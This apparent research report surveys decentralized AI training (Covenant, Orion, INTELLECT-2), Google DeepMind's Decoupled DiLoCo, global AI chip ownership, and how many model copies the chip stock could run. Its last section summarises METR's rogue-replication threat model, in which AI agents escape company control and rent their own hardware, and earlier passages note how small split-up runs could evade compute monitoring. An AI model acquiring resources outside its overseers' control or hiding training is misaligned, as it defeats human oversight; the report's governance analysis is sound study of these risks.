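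A sixteen-card Orion copy costs $20 an hour and a single card costs $1.25, compared with $50 for a Covenant peer. This makes Orion much cheaper to join, but it doesn't make training much cheaper, because the reported speeds imply that a Covenant peer does about 2.7 times as much work per hour as an Orion copy.

The cards were also identical, reliable and under the company's control. Macrocosmos had opened an earlier version, with a 15-billion-parameter model, to the public in June 2025, but overload and deliberate attacks brought the system down almost at once. The company plans to add the difficulties back one at a time: mixed hardware, machines that can drop out at short notice, untrusted participants, and finally gaming cards and Macs. Home connections would especially slow synchronization. One card's share of the weights is 12.5 GB at 16 bits per weight, which would take 28 minutes to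 upload at 60 Mbit/s, and Orion didn't compress this data.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In reinforcement learning, most of the machine time is spent generating attempts at problems, which only requires running the model. A distant machine can download the current weights, generate attempts by itself, and send back the text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 KB, while a Covenant peer had to upload 2 GB.

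The weights still have to travel in the other direction. For a 32-billion-parameter model, they take up 64 GB at 16 bits and take about two and a half hours to download at 60 Mbit/s. Developers get around this delay with asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which machines generate text using weights that are a few updates old, often two to five, while the next version downloads.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI calls the largest decentralized run of this kind. More than 800 machines generated attempts at problems to further train QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model. The method compares attempts at the same problem, so a group provides no training signal if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. The system discards those groups, so each update requires more attempts. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as the ones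 that updated the weights.

This could matter more than Covenant or Orion, because much of the recent progress in AI has come from post-training. According to figures in 机器之心, three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost identical results after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index still rose from 130 to 140.5. People with a strong open-weight model could try for similar gains without pretraining a model themselves.

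However, each machine that generates attempts must be able to run the model. One or two gaming cards can run QwQ-32B, but K3 needs a stack of Macs or an eight-chip server. Downloading a full set of new K3 weights would also take seven hours, even at 500 Mbit/s. Training only a small set of added weights, as LMSYS did with K3, would avoid most of that download. Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3.

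### The distance to the frontier

No larger training run over the internet seems to have followed Covenant in the nine months to December 2026. The closest open project is Marin, which began at Stanford University and uses a single cluster. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, that the team began training in August. The plan, according to 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), is to use 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on eleven Nvidia racks over about three months. That is between five and six times the compute Covenant used over its permissionless network, from a project with ten full-time staff.

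In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute behind the largest commercial models, such as xAI's Grok 4. A year later the comparison looks somewhat different. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports Anthropic's pretraining results. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many took far less.

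| Training run | FLOP | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B (stopped early) | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 1/720 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 1/8 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Marin (one cluster) | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 210 |

In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says that the Claude figure includes reinforcement learning. backslashN calls the figure very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because clusters too small to be monitored may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" allows for the possibility that the largest models, Fable and Mythos, used more compute. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods would reduce this to about 10²⁶. If so, a network would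 still need about 200 times Covenant's compute to reproduce a model that was at the frontier in June.

An internet project would also need the training methods that frontier laboratories use. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, and he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever training a model on more than 10²⁶ FLOP. But he considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since a laboratory also uses it for experiments and for generating training text. An internet project has to rely on published methods or run its own experiments, so it would probably produce a weaker model with 10²⁶ FLOP than a frontier laboratory would.

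### Can internet training catch up?

Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while that of frontier runs had grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in mid-2031. Epoch AI concluded that training over the internet was unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

The 20-fold rate already looks too high. The early projects were tiny, which made fast growth easier. From INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant in March 2026, compute rose eightfold in about 16 months, or roughly fivefold a year. Growth of 20-fold a year would have led to a training run of about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December 2026, but nobody seems to have done one that large. The table starts from Covenant for the fixed target of 10²⁶ FLOP and from Epoch AI's projection for the moving target.

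| Yearly growth of internet runs | Reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Catch up with the largest runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | end of 2027 | mid-2031 |
| 10-fold | mid-2028 | end of 2036 |
| 5-fold | mid-2029 | never |

The frontier may be growing more slowly than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. If frontier training runs grew only that fast, internet runs growing 20-fold a year would catch up in early 2030, but at their recent fivefold rate they would not catch up until the 2040s. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore holds up well for the largest runs, but an internet run could match the compute behind most of the Claude models of 2026 before 2030 if growth continued at its recent pace.

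Bandwidth probably won't stop training over the internet from scaling up. Before Covenant finished, Epoch AI estimated that better compression alone would allow a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1, trained with 64 times the compute. Covenant's model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1 but trained on about as many tokens, so it used only eight times as much compute, because the network had too few chips to do more.

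Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take about 2,900 peers as fast as Covenant's, or 23,000 B200s. Renting them at $50 an hour per server would cost around $350 million. By the rule that every eightfold increase in machines divides the useful compute by 1.5, the actual cost would be several times higher. Organizers could limit that loss by using fewer, larger peers, but those peers would be more like ordinary data centers.

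Epoch AI uses two older networks to judge whether volunteers could gather that much hardware. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on people's home computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, it would perform 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, a fifth of the target. This assumes that every operation would contribute to training, while Orion's cards achieved about 31% of their rated speed. Folding@home could also give each computer a small, separate job, so no computer had to hold part of a huge model or stay synchronized with the others.

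The other network is Bitcoin, whose equipment Epoch AI values at about $30 billion. That would pay for a data center drawing a gigawatt of power, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The comparison is only about money, because Bitcoin's specialized chips can't train models. Miners bought their equipment because the network paid them in bitcoin, which they could sell. Covenant's peers also earned a cryptocurrency, but the model is free to download and brings in no obvious revenue, so a network of this kind may depend on investors who keep buying the currency.

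From these two cases, Epoch AI estimates that the networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. It lists Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data center. The batch sizes and times reported by Lidin and colleagues imply less than a tenth of that, around 8.5 × 10¹⁶ with 20 peers. Epoch AI's growth range fits the lower number, so the higher one may be a slip. If so, the gap to the largest data centers was closer to 3,500-fold than 300-fold.

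Most of the hardware in these runs was data center equipment. INTELLECT-1 used up to 14 servers with eight H100s each, Covenant's peers were servers with eight B200s, and Orion used single cards at five commercial sites. A government could reach many of the participants through the cloud companies that rent out such machines. But it would have to know what to look for, because a Covenant peer has only eight chips and looks to the cloud company like any other customer's server.

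## Decoupled DiLoCo: one training run across distant data centers

Covenant's organizers were short of chips. Large companies can buy hundreds of thousands of them but struggle to find enough power in one place. And the more chips train together, the more often one of them breaks down. In April 2026 Google DeepMind published Decoupled DiLoCo, a method that eases both problems by letting groups of chips in different data centers train independently and combining their work as it arrives.

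### Why one broken chip stops the others

Ordinary data parallelism synchronizes all the machines after every step, so each step takes as long as the slowest machine needs, and a failure anywhere halts the whole run. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside Prometheus* that Meta had one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours while training its Muse Wonder models, close to the one per 51,000 it recorded for Llama 3. At that rate, the million chips Meta plans for its Prometheus cluster would run for 2.8 minutes between interruptions.

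Elastic training, which Google has described for Gemini 2.5, reduces the damage by dropping the group of chips around the fault and continuing with the rest. But every chip still has to pause while the software reorganizes the run. The original DiLoCo doesn't solve this either, because all its machines have to take part in each exchange.

### One round, step by step

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divide the chips into groups called learners, eight in most of their tests. Each learner holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the text. A separate program, the syncer, runs on ordinary processors and keeps the shared version of the weights. It divides the weights into 24 fragments and updates one fragment per training step, so each fragment gets its turn every 24 steps. A fragment's turn goes like this:

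1. Each learner finishes a training step and tells the syncer how many steps and tokens it has completed since it last received this fragment.
2. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners have reported. In most tests the minimum was one. It then waits a little longer for slower learners, as long as the whole exchange can still finish within two training steps.
3. It collects the fragment from every learner that has reported and, as in the original DiLoCo, applies the average of their changes to the shared version.
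4. It sends the new fragment to all the learners, which overwrite their own copies of it. They have kept training the whole time.

The average gives more weight to learners that have done more work:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

Suppose one learner has processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps, while another has lost half its chips and processed 12 million in 24 steps. Their weights are 24 and 6. If a parameter rose by 0.020 in the first learner and fell by 0.010 in the second, the weighted average change is (24 × 0.020 − 6 × 0.010) ÷ 30 = +0.014. A learner that is down gets a weight of zero.

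For most of the model, the syncer averages the size and direction of the learners' changes separately. Different learners' changes point in almost unrelated directions, so a plain average of eight changes would be about a third the size of each one.

After a short interruption, a learner continues with slightly outdated weights, which the normal updates replace within 24 steps. After a long interruption, it copies the weights from a healthy learner, which doesn't have to stop. It stores the updates that arrive during the transfer and applies them afterward.

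### Training through failures

Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated clusters of up to 2.4 million chips, each failing once a year on average, and used a few thousand real chips. The table shows goodput, the share of the chips' time spent on useful training.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 58% | 40% |
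| 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Eight learners with 1.2 million chips in total do as well as one elastic cluster with 150,000, because each learner has only 150,000 chips and a failure stops only one learner.

Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with 27%. Elastic training's 58% is a fairer comparison, since Google already has that method. The simulation's assumed failure rate is also about five times Meta's. At Meta's rate, a cluster of 800,000 chips would fail as often as the simulated cluster of 150,000, where eight learners raise goodput from 88% to 98%. On 800,000 chips, that gain is still equivalent to about 80,000 chips. Meta reports goodput of more than 85% for its pretraining runs on Prometheus.

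Independent learners can also use different chips. In one test, four learners ran on Google's TPU v5p chips and four on another generation. The slowest was 18% behind the fastest, before the researchers added further variation. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, goodput was 84%. When it went ahead as soon as one had reported, goodput rose to 100%, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6% to 25.7% because most updates came from a single learner. Adding the short wait in step 2 raised the score to 37.0% and kept goodput at 100%.

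A company could also add learners whenever chips are free, for example at night. In one test, a run that started with four learners and sometimes had sixteen took 62% as long as a run with four throughout. Data parallelism with the same extra chips took 80% as long because it lost more time adding them.

### Bandwidth and the run across four regions

Sending one fragment at a time during training greatly reduces the connection speed the sites need. The researchers also found that rounding the changes to 4 bits caused almost no loss, but rounding them to 2 bits ruined the model. Covenant used 2-bit values successfully, perhaps because its error feedback carried the rounding errors forward.

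Douillard, Rush and colleagues calculate the bandwidth needed to keep chips computing 95% of the time while training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centers. With one-second steps, data parallelism needs 198 Gbit/s and Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 Gbit/s. With five-second steps, data parallelism needs 40 Gbit/s and Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.17 Gbit/s. If the requirement grows in proportion to the model, Decoupled DiLoCo would need about 95 Gbit/s to train a model the size of Kimi K3 with five-second steps, which is less than the 800 Gbit/s that a single channel on a modern optical fiber carries. Data parallelism would need 22,000 Gbit/s.

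Google also tested the method over real distances by training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and three in the West. According to Douillard, the connections carried 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which existing links between data centers can provide. The run was about as fast as one with all the learners in the same building.

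The announcement also says this was more than 20 times faster than conventional training. The paper puts the difference at more than 10 to 20 times and calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because nobody would plan a conventional run across four regions with so little bandwidth. The useful result is that distance barely slowed the new method.

### Final model quality

The researchers trained versions of Google's Gemma 4 with both methods and averaged their scores over seven text tests and seven image tests. The last row shows results for a mixture-of-experts model. None of these runs included simulated failures.

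| Model | Training tokens | Text: standard | Text: eight learners | Images: standard | Images: eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 26 billion | 55.1% | 54.4% | 38.2% | 37.6% |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 47.2% |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 55.3% |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1% | 69.8% | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4% | 67.9% | 54.9% | 55.1% |

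Simulated failures barely changed the scores. With 1.2 million simulated chips, the 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens scored 69.8% on text and 58.6% on images.

The previous section estimated that spreading training over eight machines lowers quality as much as dividing the compute by 1.5. From the first row to the second, compute increased sevenfold and the scores rose by 7 points on text and 11 on images, so dividing the compute by 1.5 should lower them by about 1.5 and 2.3 points. In the first three rows, the text scores show no such loss and the image scores show about half of it. With a trillion training tokens, the image scores show no loss either.

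These are small models, however. The largest run in the table used 3 × 10²² FLOP, a sixteenth of Covenant-72B's compute. The paper gives no test scores for the larger 12-billion-parameter model that Google trained across four regions.

### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

A company with enough money can train across distant sites without DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run that uses ordinary data parallelism at 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and together the plants would supply 10 gigawatts. That would power about 3.7 million Nvidia GB200 chips, enough for 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days.

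Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters, about 26 times as many as K3. The sites would process 1.1 billion tokens per update and have 4.8 seconds for each one. To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, they would have to exchange gradients within about a quarter of a second:

- A signal needs 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber, or 24 milliseconds for the whole 4,800-kilometer ring.
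- At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients come to 1.15 million gigabits. At 6 million Gbit/s, sending them takes 190 milliseconds.

That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable across the Atlantic, but the network would cost only about $410 million. Laying the fiber would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. The data centers would cost $90 billion to build, and the racks of chips another $150 billion.

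The design depends on its large batch of 1.1 billion tokens, about 17 times the largest that DeepSeek-V3 used. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, estimated that three-month training runs of more than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would waste much of their hardware's time moving data, even at a single site, unless developers could use much larger batches.

If Decoupled DiLoCo reduced the required bandwidth by the same proportion as for K3, the sites would need about 2,400 Gbit/s instead of 6 million. One pair of fibers could carry 20 times that much, while Epoch AI's design needs about 120 pairs. Using fewer fibers would save little money, since most of the cost is digging the trench, but a company could lease existing fiber instead of getting permits for a new route through several states.

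Even though the network is affordable, Epoch AI expects companies to first build the largest single sites they can. Every long link adds a point of failure, and coordinating the sites complicates the software. Each location also has its own permits, rules and labor market. A single site can run any training method that works across distant sites, and future methods that need more communication might work only there.

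Limits on electricity supply, however, favor spreading large clusters across several sites. Utilities hesitate to build multi-gigawatt connections for a customer that might go bankrupt, and requests for more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process. Epoch AI therefore expects single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and expects clusters above 10 gigawatts to be split across linked sites.

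### What large developers do in 2026

Developers already train across many buildings on one campus. Lee and colleagues describe Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, as hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings that work as a single machine. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between neighboring buildings.

Microsoft has gone much further, using a dedicated fiber network to connect its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the network is meant for training new models at a larger scale than before. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says in TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"* that training now takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that".

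Smaller companies can buy something similar. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a cloud service that combines the GPUs of two data centers 83 kilometers apart. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks between regions.

The largest known training runs still keep their chips synchronized. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Sur, 2026) describes the network protocol that OpenAI and Microsoft used to train their latest frontier models. The protocol spreads data over many paths and avoids broken ones, so many network faults no longer interrupt the run, but the training is still synchronous. No developer seems to have announced a frontier model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo.

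### Many buildings, one owner

If a fire or a power cut shut down one of eight equal learners, training would continue at about seven-eighths of its speed. The model would survive too, because every learner has a full copy of the weights. (For the same reason, a thief would need to get into only one of the eight sites.)

An order to the owner would stop all eight learners. Microsoft owns the chips at Fairwater Atlanta, and a government that wanted to halt a run there and in Wisconsin would need to contact only one company. It might also be able to go through other companies. Epoch AI lists the data center company QTS as the builder of the Atlanta site and OpenAI as a likely user. WhiteFibre's service runs in two QTS buildings over fiber from another company, Zayo. An owner could make this harder by putting learners in several countries, since a government can send inspectors only to sites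 on its own territory. But the government could still give orders to a company based in its territory.

Sites like these are also hard to hide. Epoch AI used satellite and drone images and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that Fairwater Atlanta has 636 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to about 769,000 H100s. Even the smallest site in the 10-gigawatt design would sit beside a power plant and draw 300 megawatts.

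Smaller runs would be harder to detect. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a five-hundredth of the run in Epoch AI's design. At the same efficiency, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 20 megawatts for 100 days, or 2.5 megawatts at each of eight sites. At the speed Covenant's chips reached, it would need about three times as much power. Sites of that size would look like ordinary small data centers, and with Decoupled DiLoCo they wouldn't need their own fiber. Epoch AI notes that splitting a cluster among very small data centers has little benefit, "except perhaps for concealing them". The owner would still have to buy or rent at least 7,000 of Nvidia's best chips.

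## Who holds the world's AI chips and how many copies they could run

Seven thousand of Nvidia's best chips make up about 0.1% of the computing power that chipmakers had sold for AI by late 2025. Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they own, so most of what outsiders know comes from Epoch AI's estimates.

### Counting chips from sales

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom (which produces Google's TPU chips) report their revenue every quarter. Epoch AI combines those reports with analysts' estimates and press coverage to work out how many chips of each kind they sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains how it then converts the chips to a common unit, the H100-equivalent:

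H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million.

Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI simulates a range of plausible values and reports the median, along with the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Timing is also uncertain, because Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers chips to a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not start work until months later. The count leaves out chips that vendors haven't sold yet, and its figures for Chinese owners leave out smuggled chips.

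In late December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, counting only Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainiums. A fuller database in January also included AMD and Huawei. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), those chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses.

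By May the estimate for all chips sold by the end of 2025 had risen to about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which gives about 16 million for those sold by the end of September. The earlier December figure therefore probably describes sales up to the autumn. It is also a reasonable estimate of the number running at the end of the year if chips take about three months to go from sale to use. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running.

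Epoch AI doesn't seem to have published a world total for any later date, but its growth figures allow a projection. Its *Data Insights* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continues from the 4 million H100-equivalents sold in the last quarter of 2025, total sales would reach about 31 million by mid-2026 and 49 million by the end of the year.

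In the news report *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, Liang (2026) writes that more than 60 large sites, finished or under construction, had the capacity of 12 million H100s in July, roughly 27% of the world's deployed total. That implies a higher world total of 44 million. But the sites on an Epoch AI list from around June add up to only about 9.4 million for the start of July, so the 12 million may include unfinished buildings. If the world total were 31 million, 9.4 million would be 30% of it, close to the reported 27%.

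### Five owners and many buildings

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A rough check gives a similar figure. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI attributes a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia chips. So the five companies have around 30% of the total in Nvidia chips. Google's and Amazon's own chips make up much of the other 40%, which brings the five companies' share to nearly 70%.

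The table divides the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. The Chinese row is based on China's share of the computing power delivered since 2022, and the last row is the remainder, so both are approximate.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together | 6.9 million | 35% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
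| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.6 million | 3% |
| Companies in China | 2.0 million | 10% |
| Everyone else | 3.2 million | 16% |

The chips are also concentrated in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share is still rising. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that it was 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026.

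Only a small share of these chips is at any one site. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 470,000 H100-equivalents on December 23, 2025, or about 3% of the chips then running, according to a list by Epoch AI. The five largest sites on the list together had 1.65 million, or 10%. In an earlier estimate that December, Epoch AI called New Carlisle the largest site but gave an out-of-date figure of about 300,000, less than 2% of the stock.

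According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the largest site by November 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI had forecast that it would have 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July, which would be 3.5% of all H100-equivalents sold by then under the projection above. Huawei's data center in Horinger, one of the largest in China, has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

At the end of 2025, the five largest sites held about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so a government that shut them down would have left the rest running. The five largest owners, all American companies, held most of the world's total, so orders to those companies would have covered far more than closing the sites.

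The companies that train the best-known models often don't own the chips they use. For example, Amazon owns the New Carlisle data center that Anthropic uses. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic to a million or more, nearly all rented. Together with xAI, the two companies used 20–30% of the AI computing power then running. Google's and Meta's AI laboratories used perhaps another 15%. A government could cut off OpenAI or Anthropic by ordering the companies that rent them chips to stop, though others could then use those chips.

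### 490,000 copies of Kimi K3

Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s. If every copy used 32 H100-equivalents, the December 2025 stock would hold:

15.7 million ÷ 32 ≈ 490,000 copies

One percent of the stock could run about 4,900 copies. Hyperstack charged $2 an hour for each chip, and at that price, running those copies for a year would cost $2.75 billion.

Each copy can serve many users. LMSYS ran 48 coding agents at once on eight GB300 chips, which count as about 18 H100-equivalents. At that rate, the whole stock could run around 41 million such agents, and 1% of it could run 410,000, each writing about 11 tokens per second. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, reached similar numbers by starting from the amount of fast memory manufacturers are expected to ship, because memory limits how many AI chips can be built. They found the hardware produced over the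 next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

Google's and Amazon's chips need different software from Nvidia's, so someone would have to adapt K3 to run on them. Counting only Nvidia's chips, which make up 60% of the stock, reduces the total to about 290,000 copies.

### Why speed is a poor guide to copies

A more basic problem with the copy count is that H100-equivalents measure how fast a chip does arithmetic, while the number of chips that one copy of K3 needs depends mainly on memory. Epoch AI cautions that the conversion ignores differences in memory and is most accurate for training. For example, the H200 and H100 count the same because they are equally fast at arithmetic, but SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H200 with 141 GB of memory and the H100 with 80 GB.

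The table's chip counts for the H200 and H20 assume that K3 is split the way Hyperstack split it, which works only when the number of chips is a power of two. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules.

| Chip | Speed in H100-equivalents | Memory | Chips for one copy of K3 | The same in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 32 | 32 |
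| H200 | 1 | 141 GB | 16 | 16 |
| B200 | 2.3 | 180 GB | 16 | 36 |
| B300 | 2.3 | 288 GB | 8 | 18 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 96 GB | 32 | 5 |

If the December stock consisted entirely of B200s, it would hold about 430,000 copies. If it consisted of B300s, it would hold 860,000.

The choice of unit affects China's share most. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power because it relies on weaker chips, so its average chip is about half as fast as the average elsewhere. But a slow chip can have plenty of memory, as the H20 does, so China's share of the copies the world's chips could hold is probably closer to 18% than to 10%. China's copies would process long prompts slowly but generate text at a reasonable speed, since the H20 has slightly more memory bandwidth than the H100.

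### What the chips are already doing

Loading 490,000 copies of K3 would require first stopping nearly everything else the chips do. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing power goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers and companies that pay for Gemini. The rest serves Google's own research and products. Outsiders estimated that in mid-2025 about half of Meta's computing power went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements, although the company has since shifted more of it to frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use their chips for research, training and answering users.

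In December 2025 Epoch AI thought that a significant fraction of the world's AI chips could be idle for long periods. That looks less likely after GPU rental prices rose in 2026. By May they were up about 30%, and Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, which has around 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Even if the Colossus 2 part were as large as Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying up to $2.85 per hour for each H100-equivalent, well above Hyperstack's $2. Anyone who wanted 1% of the world's chips would have to outbid customers like Anthropic or wait for new chips.

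Epoch AI expects the shortage to get worse for agents, whose long working histories take up a lot of memory. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, it predicts that access to the best models will become more expensive and that everyday users will move to smaller ones.

### Outside the largest owners

The last row of the ownership table covers smaller cloud companies, governments, universities and ordinary businesses. Together they hold 3.2 million H100-equivalents, enough to run 100,000 copies of K3. The 1% in the example is only a twentieth of that total. Much of this hardware is still in large blocks. The cloud company CoreWeave, for example, had 130,000 H100-equivalents at one site in Denton, Texas, by February 2026, enough for about 4,000 copies. Like Amazon, a cloud company of this kind has known customers and a known address.

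University clusters are small by comparison. There is no good count of them, but one example is Marin, the project that began at Stanford, which trains on eleven Nvidia racks. That would be 792 chips if each rack has 72, and they could run up to 99 copies of K3 if they are B300s. Volunteer networks are smaller still. Covenant's averaged 17 active servers.

Epoch AI doesn't count gaming cards. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, estimated in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) that gaming cards made up about 10% of the computing power available for running models. The stock of data center chips was then around 7 million H100-equivalents, so gaming cards would have added about 0.7 million. The stock of data center chips has since grown much faster than that of gaming cards, whose share had probably fallen to around 5% by the end of 2025.

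A second estimate gives a similar order of magnitude. Valve's surveys of players on its Steam service have found an RTX 4090 in roughly 1% of their computers, and Steam had around 130 million monthly users in 2021. That would make 1.3 million of these cards. Each is about a third as fast as an H100, so together they would equal about 0.4 million H100s. Older and cheaper cards would add to this, but many have too little memory to run a useful model.

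Each of those 1.3 million cards could run its own copy of a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight. This one kind of gaming card could therefore run more private copies of a small model than the whole December stock could run of K3. Each copy of K3 would need dozens of gaming cards.

Desktop computers count for very little in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's unit of computing power. Four M3 Ultra Mac Studios can run a compressed K3 at 14.7 tokens per second, but their combined arithmetic speed is only about 0.05 H100-equivalents. Ten thousand such clusters could run ten thousand copies of K3, yet would count as only about 500 H100s. Apple doesn't publish Mac Studio sales by memory size, so the actual number of clusters is unknown, but it is likely to be small because each costs about $64,000.

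### Capacity for agents is growing faster than computing power

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) reported that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. At those rates, agent capacity doubles about every five and a half months and computing power about every nine. So each H100-equivalent could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

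The numbers differ because *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by their arithmetic speed. Agents depend heavily on memory and links because their long histories need large KV caches. A B300 has 2.3 times the H100's arithmetic speed but 3.6 times its memory, so it can hold more of these histories for each unit of computing power. Faster links let more chips share one copy of the weights, which leaves still more memory for the caches.

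The 4.6-fold growth comes from hardware alone. If developers also make models that need fewer active parameters or a smaller cache, the number of agents grows by more than that.

The faster growth has opposing effects on control. The largest owners buy most of the new chips, so they get most of the new capacity. But the same improvement lets a small owner who buys new hardware run a given number of agents on fewer chips. It also makes estimates of how many agents a cluster can run go out of date within months.

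### Could an outsider gather enough chips?

In 2024, METR analyzed how much hardware AI agents could acquire if they ran outside any company's control and paid their own costs. It found no decisive barrier to their doing this on a large scale. Its researchers disagreed about agents with only the minimum abilities needed, particularly whether they would ever acquire more than 10,000 H100s.

Ten thousand H100s could hold 312 copies of K3. Based on LMSYS's results, which came from newer chips, the same computing power could run about 26,000 coding agents. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost $175 million a year. They would have made up about 0.15% of the world's AI computing power when METR published its analysis, and would make up about 0.02% of the 49 million projected for the end of 2026. The global chip supply is therefore not much of an obstacle to running this many copies.

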